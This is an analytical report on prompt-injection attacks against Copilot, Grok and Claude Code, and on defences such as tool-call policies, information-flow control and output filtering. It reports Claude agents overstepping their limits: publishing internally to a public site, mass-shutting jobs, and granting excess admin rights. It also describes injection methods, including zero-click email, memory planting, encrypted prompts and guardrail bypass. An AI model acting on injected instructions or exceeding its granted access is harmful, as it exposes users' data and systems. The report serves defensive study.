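Researchers have also attacked AI assistants that companies and consumers already use. These attacks test everything a developer has put around its model, including controls that most laboratory studies leave out. In each case below, the protection came from the assistant's developer, not from a separate security product.

### Email attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

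Microsoft 365 Copilot closely resembles the mail assistant, since it can read an employee's work email, chats and files. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. A year later the same team, at the network-security company Cato Networks, found three more ways to steal data from Copilot by email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) calls these attacks "zero-click"; the employee doesn't have to open the attacker's message. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the message stays in her inbox until she asks Copilot for something and Copilot retrieves the message. Copilot then sends confidential data to the attacker's server.

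At least two protections failed. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacks got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection. The block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox, which Microsoft's documentation described, also failed. This second failure is more worrying because such a block is supposed to work even when nobody has recognised the attack.

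Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, before Cato published its findings on 3 December. Cato knew of no customers attacked this way, but its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security, so it benefits from that conclusion. Still, finding three new routes in a product that had already had one such flaw suggests that Microsoft has been blocking individual exit routes while injected instructions still reach the model.

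### Harmless-looking content in Copilot and Grok

In August 2026 the data-security company Varonis published an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. A link can fill in a Copilot prompt, but the user is supposed to decide whether to submit it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an undocumented feature that let a link submit the prompt automatically. After one click on a link to Microsoft's genuine website, Copilot processed the attacker's text as if the user had typed it. A detector that checks the user's prompts less strictly than a stranger's email would have checked this text less strictly too.

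The attacker could have obtained any data the user had connected to Copilot, such as her Gmail, calendar and files. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The data left in an ordinary web request, encoded so that a filter looking for passwords was less likely to recognise it. Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked for a summary. The instructions stayed until she deleted them, even if she changed her password.

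Varonis found the hidden feature by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link couldn't submit a prompt, until an answer explained how one could. A victim's security team has no chance to notice this kind of practice on a private copy. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released its fixes on 18 August 2026. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to the United Nations University.

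In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a separate Varonis attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that could steal login codes, emails and company files, also after one click.

An attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, shows how content can pass a scan and become dangerous later. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, put encrypted instructions on a web page along with the means to decrypt them. Guardrails typically scan a page as fixed text, which in this case contained no readable instructions. Grok decrypted the instructions while summarising the page and followed them, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). The attacker could obtain the user's chats and other personal information. The researchers reported the flaw in June, but Grok was still leaking data when journalists covered it in August.

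Townsend (2026) reports in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that the same technique also got around safety rules in Google's Gemini. That use is closer to jailbreaking than to data theft.

Training a detector on more examples of malicious wording wouldn't have helped when the page arrived, because the text was still encrypted. The detector would have needed to decrypt the text itself or check again after the model had decrypted it. A company could also block every page that contains encrypted text, but this would cause false alarms for software developers and others who work with such pages.

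### Claude Code's Auto Mode: 0 percent and 80 percent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for approval before it ran a command. Auto Mode replaces these requests with a classifier that checks each tool call and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Separate probes scan web pages, files and other incoming content for prompt injections and add a warning when they find one. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026.

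*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) explains that the classifier receives the agent's tool calls but not their results. This makes the classifier harder to trick, since an injected web page never reaches it directly. But it also has to judge a command without seeing the files and pages that might show why the command is dangerous.

Before making Auto Mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs. No attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Twelve days after the change, security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi) reported success rates of 60 to 80 percent against the same model and mode in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the number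 of successful runs for each of Rehberger's variants.

| | Trajectory Labs | Rehberger |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 72 scenarios | 3 variants |
| Runs against Opus 5 | 10 per scenario, 720 in all | 5 per variant, 15 in all |
| Target when developing the attacks | Claude Opus 4.7, an older model | Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode |
| What counted as success | An action that could irreversibly harm the user, such as leaking data | The attacker's code ran on the user's machine |
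| Successful runs | 0 | 3, 3 and 4 (10 in all) |

Rehberger's attack began with a request for Claude to summarise a website. The site offered an archive of files that included a program for reading them. Claude refused to run that program and wrote its own. Rehberger had planned for the refusal. Claude's program was harmless in itself, but running it among his files also ran his code. That code only opened the calculator, as is customary in such demonstrations, but a criminal's code could have done much more with the user's access. One variant of the attack started a second Claude agent with its own tools.

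Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs measured how often a varied set of attacks, developed for an older model, worked on newer ones, while Rehberger measured how often an attack worked after he had designed it for this target. If Trajectory Labs had included his attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked in seven of ten runs, the overall success rate would still have been about 1 percent (7 of 730). An average over many attacks is a poor guide to how well the best one works, which matters because an attacker needs only one.

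The 720 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they test only 72 different attacks, ten times each. If 4 percent of all attacks of this type worked reliably, a random sample of 72 would still include none of them about 5 percent of the time.

The test also provides almost no evidence of what Auto Mode itself contributed. With all permission checks turned off, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time. If the three models in the test each faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160, so Auto Mode had only two attacks to stop. Some of the attacks were effective against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03 percent succeeded with its own checks off and 5.83 percent with its automatic review on. The result is decent evidence that newer Claude models themselves resist attacks built for an older one.

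Rehberger's figure comes from 15 runs, so the true success rate of his attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. It also excludes any attempts that failed while he was developing the attacks. Rehberger considers the results representative of a motivated attacker but not comprehensive.

Other work suggests that he didn't just get lucky. *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that two researchers beat Auto Mode with very different attacks. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack, hidden in a software library's source code, that works when someone asks an agent to check the library for security problems. The attack got both Claude Code in Auto Mode and OpenAI's Codex in its equivalent mode to run the attacker's code. The affected models included Claude Sonnet 5, which also had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs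 test.

Anthropic told Rehberger that Auto Mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of the company's view, which is that Auto Mode is a convenience that relies on a best-effort classifier and is "not a security guarantee". Anthropic had not commented publicly on the finding when The Next Web published the article, but its announcement of Auto Mode had acknowledged that the feature does not eliminate risk. Shortly before the launch, however, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Customers would do better to plan around the reply to Rehberger than around Wu's statement.

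Auto Mode may still be safer than having a person approve each step. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. Only 143 rejected it, while Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. But Rehberger's attack led Claude to run what looked like a routine step in reading some files, so a person would probably have allowed it too.

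Willison points out that in a few of Rehberger's runs, Auto Mode's classifier blocked the agent when it tried to stop the harmful code.

Auto Mode is a check built in by the model's own developer, so its failure doesn't show that a third-party guardrail would have failed. But a guardrail that inspects Claude Code's tool calls through hooks would have received much the same harmless-looking command. To do better, it would have had to examine the attacker's files or monitor what the command did as it ran, as an endpoint sensor can.

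### Demonstrations and real attacks

All these cases are demonstrations by researchers, though news coverage can obscure this. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The "hackers" were Cato's researchers, who published their findings after Microsoft had fixed the flaws.

The BrowseSafe++ collection shows that attackers plant injections on real websites. Most of those injections use explicit wording and few worked on the first try, so the injections an agent encounters on the web are probably much cruder than ReLeak or Rehberger's attack. But the number of pages in the collection doesn't show how often agents encounter injections or whether anyone lost anything as a result.

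None of these cases is a confirmed theft of data or money by a criminal using prompt injection. Varonis saw no evidence that criminals had used CoSnitch, Cato knew of no criminal use of ReLeak, and the reports on Grok and Claude Code describe researchers' own tests.

This is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, since criminals have no reason to publish an attack that still works. Varonis also says that CoSnitch's outgoing request looks the same as Copilot's other page requests, and that a planted memory leaves no log entry that security tools would flag. If so, a company might well not know it had lost data this way. Microsoft can search its own server records, but an investigator would still have to work out which requests the user had intended.

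Anthropic has described several actions by Claude that Auto Mode stopped inside the company. In one case, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to shut down about 2,000 running computing jobs or services at once. In a third, it tried to grant full administrative control when someone had asked only for permission to read billing data. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of the three to an attacker. These are only a few examples from one company, but they fit Gartner's prediction that most unauthorised agent actions will come from misguided behaviour and breaches of company policy.

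### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Published incidents can't show a guardrail's failure rate, which is the number of attacks it misses divided by the number it faces. They include only the misses that someone noticed and disclosed, and they leave out the attacks the guardrail stopped. Researchers also have much less reason to write about failed attempts to break a product.

The number of known Copilot flaws depends on what counts as one flaw. Varonis says CoSnitch was its third Copilot flaw of 2026, and ReLeak adds three more, for a total of six, or eight if the three weaknesses in CoSnitch count separately. Either total partly reflects how many researchers study Microsoft's products, so it can't show that Copilot is less safe than a rival with no published flaws. The totals also don't measure how many users were exposed, since a single flaw may have affected millions or only those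 with an unusual setting.

Vendors' own counts of blocked actions don't measure how well their guardrails work. At the software company Gusto, Auto Mode has blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But someone would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous, and the figure excludes any dangerous actions that Auto Mode allowed.

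## Defences that work without recognising the attack

A company can also assume that some injections will reach the model unnoticed, and limit the damage they can do. Action-level controls do this by restricting what an agent may do, whatever text it has read. Red Hat describes a simple one, which it credits to Tim Kellogg. An agent may have no more than two of these three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out.

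The mail assistant has all three, and removing any one would make it less useful to the employee. The methods in this section mostly let the agent keep all three and restrict how it combines them.

### Fixed rules on tool calls

Progent, a research system from three universities, checks every tool call against a list of permitted calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe how it works:

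1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model turns the user's request into a list of rules. For "summarise this email", the list might permit only opening that email.
2. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary program code compares the tool's name and arguments with the list. It blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why, so the agent can carry on with the task.
3. After a tool returns its result, the language model may propose a new list, because some tasks turn out to need more tools.
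4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, works out whether the new list would allow any call that the old one didn't. If it would, someone has to approve the change.

A new list takes effect automatically only if the old list already allows every call that the new one allows. Even if the hidden paragraph fooled both the agent and the model that writes the rules, the solver would still detect that the new list adds permission to send mail, because it only compares the two lists.

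On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with little effect on ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Without updates, the first list cut the rate to 2.5 percent. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions that would need a person's approval.

Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that uses only actions the task requires. Progent also doesn't check the text an agent writes.

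The quality of the rules matters a great deal. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested 33 harmful variants of tool calls against four sets of rules. A list of permitted tools let 27 through, simple checks on the arguments let through 18, more careful checks 6, and rules tied to the particular task 1. A company that writes a rule about recipients should therefore test it as thoroughly as any other security software.

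### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models, an idea that Willison had proposed earlier. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains the design:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and none of the untrusted content. It writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
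3. When a step needs something from an email, such as a date or a summary, a second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns it. This model can't give instructions to the planner.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags and either allows or denies the call.

The first three steps prevent the hidden paragraph from adding a step to the plan. The tags deal with a subtler attack, in which a correct plan uses false data. For example, if the employee asks the assistant to reply to the supplier's accounts department, the email could give the attacker's address as the department's.

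*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built by Microsoft researchers. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

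Two rules then apply to tool calls:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending mail, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.
- The agent may send data to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people who may read the data.

FIDES can plan as it goes along. It replaces untrusted text with a placeholder, so the planning model's input shows that an email has arrived but not what it contains. The planner can also query a quarantined model and limit the answer to yes or no, for example to check whether the email contains a meeting request. An attacker may be able to change the answer, but can't fit new instructions into it.

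### One rule applied to the mail assistant

Suppose the employee's company adopts one rule of this kind, which forbids sending data from private files to an address taken from an untrusted message. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) sets up CaMeL similarly, requiring a recipient or an amount of money to come from a trusted field.

| Situation | What the assistant tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
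| The employee wants a summary, and a hidden paragraph asks for the price list | Send the list to the address in the paragraph | The rule stops the theft |
| A colleague says to send the supplier whatever they need, and the email openly asks for the list | Send the list to the address in the email | The rule blocks honest work |
| The employee types the supplier's address and asks the assistant to send the list | Send the list to that address | The rule allows honest work |
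| The colleague makes the same request, but an attacker controls the supplier's mailbox and its address is in the company's directory | Send the list to the address in the directory | The rule allows the theft |
| The employee wants a summary, and a hidden paragraph gives false bank details | Write a false summary | The rule doesn't apply, and the attack works |

The rule stops the first attack even if the hidden paragraph has fooled the model and every detector has missed it. It also blocks the colleague's request, because in both cases a private file would go to an address taken from an outside email. The company could let the assistant look up suppliers' addresses in its own directory. That would allow most requests like the colleague's, but it would also create the gap in the fourth row.

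Legitimate tasks like the colleague's are common. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier tests for omitting helpful third-party instructions, and introduces 60 open-ended tasks that include them. An agent that refuses every instruction in an email can't do such tasks.

The false summary also gets past the more elaborate systems. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. They suggest requiring trusted arguments as well, but a summary of an outside email is untrusted by definition.

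Labels can also be wrong from the start. These systems usually treat whatever the user types as trusted, so if the employee pastes part of the email into her request, the attacker's address becomes trusted too. The agent's choice of actions can also leak information. If the assistant visits a supplier's website only when a confidential price is above a certain level, the supplier can learn something about the price from the visit. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated similar leaks in their own system.

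### Checking the output for known secrets

A simpler defence uses ordinary code to search a model's answer for text that must stay secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, compared this with other defences across nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells AI security testing.

The chatbot's system prompt contained three secrets, including a login token. An automated attacker tried to extract them by direct injection. It sent ten messages per round, scored the replies and revised its best attempts. The table shows how long each defence lasted before a serious leak, which in practice meant a leak of all three secrets.

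| Defence | Round of the first serious leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages with patterns and a model | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Giving the system prompt a higher priority | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Filtering the output | None in 500 |
| All of these together | None in 500 |

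Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and so did message screening. The researchers ran each of the last two configurations three more times and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the filter blocks answers that contain exact pieces of the system prompt and the scoring counts only exact matches as leaks. An answer that revealed a secret in paraphrased or encoded form could pass the filter and still count as safe. The study is good evidence that an attacker's prompt can't stop a text search from blocking exact matches, but it doesn't show that no secrets leaked.

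Even so, known secrets are much easier to guard than an agent's actions. The company can list its login tokens, and a chatbot never has a good reason to reveal one, so the filter can block every match without false alarms. The price list is harder to guard, because sending it is sometimes part of the job. A filter can recognise the file, but the contents don't show who asked for it. And nobody can list every false statement that an attacker might want in a summary.

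It is safer still to keep secrets out of prompts altogether, for example with credential tools like those that 1Password sells.

### Asking a person

Human approval can cover decisions that are hard to write down as rules. The colleague knows whether the supplier should have the price list, so she could approve the message the rule would block. When Shi and colleagues had a person review Progent's first list and every expansion, the attack success rate fell to zero. But they assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never approve a malicious address.

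Ordinary users are much less careful, as Anthropic's study of coding approvals showed.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated how well a reviewer catches bad requests as approval requests pile up. The reviewer starts with a 90 percent chance of catching a bad request, and each earlier request multiplies that chance by 0.93. By the eleventh request, it falls to about 44 percent (0.9 × 0.93^10), even if the reviewer has no other approvals to handle. When approval was the only defence and the attacker fully controlled the model, a severe action got through in every simulated task.

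When the software capped requests at one per task and refused the rest, severe actions fell from 100 to 17 percent, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 99.5 to 95.4 percent. All of these figures depend on the assumed reviewer, who starts out far more alert than the people in Anthropic's study.

The approval screen probably matters as much as the reviewer. A screen that asks only "Send this message?" gives the reviewer little information. A system that tracks where data came from could show that the assistant is trying to send a confidential file to an address that appears only in an outside email.

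### How well these defences hold up

In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues argued in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that researchers had tested these defences too gently. Most of the evidence for CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems came from fixed test sets. Detectors had also looked excellent on tests of this kind until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. One exception was Progent, whose developers had tried three adaptive attacks and found that they raised the attack success rate only slightly.

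Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells security for agents, then tested Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with every available attack, and repeated the test three times. Their own attack presented the malicious step as a routine part of the task, so that the model writing the rules would permit it.

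| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, attack aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (mail, calendar and files) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood an attack that Narisetty and colleagues designed with it in mind, but the attack was weak. They used one template throughout, whereas an adaptive attacker would have revised it after each failure. The template may also have made the agent less likely to act, which would explain why the attack did worse than the standard one. The result is least informative about mail, because no attack in the workspace environment worked even without a defence.

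*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test, in which an automated attacker revised each injection over six rounds, learning only how often it had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and no defence, the attacker succeeded 52.4 percent of the time. The detector PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0 percent of the adaptive ones succeeded against it. The rate was 7.7 percent against Progent and 6.4 percent against DRIFT, which also checks tool calls against a plan. The paper found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, though it usually reduced task completion the most.

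The difference was largest for vague requests, such as doing everything on a to-do list. Attacks on these tasks succeeded 46 to 54 percent of the time against the three strongest detectors and filters. Against Progent, DRIFT and a newer system called ROPE, the rate never exceeded 11 percent for any type of request. But these systems often blocked attacks by permitting only tools that read data, which would also have stopped the agent from doing the legitimate tasks on the list. Several of the researchers helped develop DRIFT or ROPE. The test also used only six rounds, and a more patient attacker might do better.

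These methods also depend on tool calls with a clear structure. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and CaMeL for a coding agent that types free-form commands. Neither adaptation made the agent measurably safer, although other adaptations might. A rule about the recipient of an email is much easier to write than one about everything a command line can do.

### What commercial products offer, and what the protection costs

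Companies can already buy several of these controls, including gateways that block particular tools and rules that stop confidential files from being emailed outside the company. In *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (Zorz, 2026), Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a more complete control, a checkpoint that Coralogix puts between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint might automatically allow an agent to read a live database, require approval before it changes anything, and block destructive actions.

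None of the vendor documentation covered so far describes tracking an address from an outside email to the recipient field of a later message, as CaMeL does. Microsoft has published the code for FIDES, but a company would have to build its agent around it. A gateway can't easily add this kind of tracking, because a tool call doesn't show which input produced its arguments.

A gateway could approximate it, though. It could check whether the recipient's address appears in an outside email but not in the employee's request or the company's directory. It could also use a cruder rule and block all outgoing mail once the agent has read anything untrusted. Costa and colleagues tested a rule much like this on an ordinary agent. The rule stopped every attack but halved the share of tasks the agent completed, from 84 to 42 percent on average. FIDES also stopped every attack and completed 50 percent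 of tasks.

Other systems lose less work:

| System | Test | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | AgentDojo, average of four environments | 84% | 50% |
| NOMOS | One AgentDojo environment | 79% | 71% |
| LEANGUARD | Simulated customer service | 73% | 71% |
| Progent with Qwen2.5-7B | AgentDojo, under attack | 45% | 27% |

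*NOMOS* (2026) and *LEANGUARD* (2026) both turn a written policy into exact checks on tool calls. NOMOS cut the attack success rate from 46.5 percent to zero, though only against a fixed attack. With LEANGUARD, the agent completed 69 percent of tasks when calls were refused without a reason, slightly fewer than when it was given one.

The losses depend heavily on the task. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which FIDES blocks on purpose. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of six open-ended tasks, because CaMeL fixes its plan before the agent reads anything. A mail assistant that only writes summaries would lose almost nothing under the same restrictions.

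Protection can also slow an agent down. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 82 seconds per task with CaMeL, compared with about 6 seconds for an unprotected agent. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Setting up the rules takes work too. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, give the example of an AI travel agent whose rules would have to list every possible destination. Their software instead monitors an agent during a trial period and turns its normal behaviour into rules. This saves effort, but the company must make sure nobody attacks the agent during the trial, and the rules may block legitimate tasks that didn't come up in it. Red Hat notes that one way of separating trusted and untrusted models has to be built for each application, so it is hard for a vendor to include in a general platform.

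Approval requests also take up employees' time. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the most protective combination of rules and human review produced 0.57 requests per ordinary task. At that rate, an employee who gave the assistant 20 tasks a day would have to answer about 11 requests, and would probably soon approve them without reading them.

### Combining them with detectors

Rules and detectors fail on different attacks, so a company gains by using both. Aljumaily and colleagues tested this with two small open models, running 156 attacks per model for each defence. Under the strictest rules, the larger model still tried to carry out the attacker's instructions in 84 percent of cases, but only 8 percent of attacks succeeded. All of the successes came from a single task, in which the agent wrote a false pressure reading into a report it was allowed to write, the industrial equivalent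 of the false summary.

When Aljumaily and colleagues added a detector and marked outside text as data, no attack succeeded on either model. The larger model completed as many ordinary tasks as before, but the smaller model's completion rate fell from 71 to 44 percent. The attacks came from a fixed set, so an adaptive attacker would probably get some false reports through.

The nine-configuration study also suggests that weak defences can work better together than alone. With the output filter removed, the remaining defences, each of which had failed badly on its own, let something leak in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scores 0.30, so none of the three secrets got out.

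A company shouldn't loosen its rules just because it also has a detector. An attacker who gets past the detector faces only the rules, so the rules determine the worst that can happen. The same applies to human review. In one simulation with weaker rules, the reviewer no longer had to approve every high-risk action, and the software instead asked for approval whenever the agent had read untrusted text. This saved work, but when the software failed to track where text had come from, severe actions rose from 1.7 to 7.7 percent.

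The company could stop the mail assistant from sending private files to addresses that appear only in outside emails, unless an employee approves. The detector would scan incoming mail and attach a warning to the summary of any suspicious message, so a false alarm wouldn't keep the email from the employee. Both layers could miss false bank details, so the company should still require staff to phone a supplier on a known number before paying into a new account.
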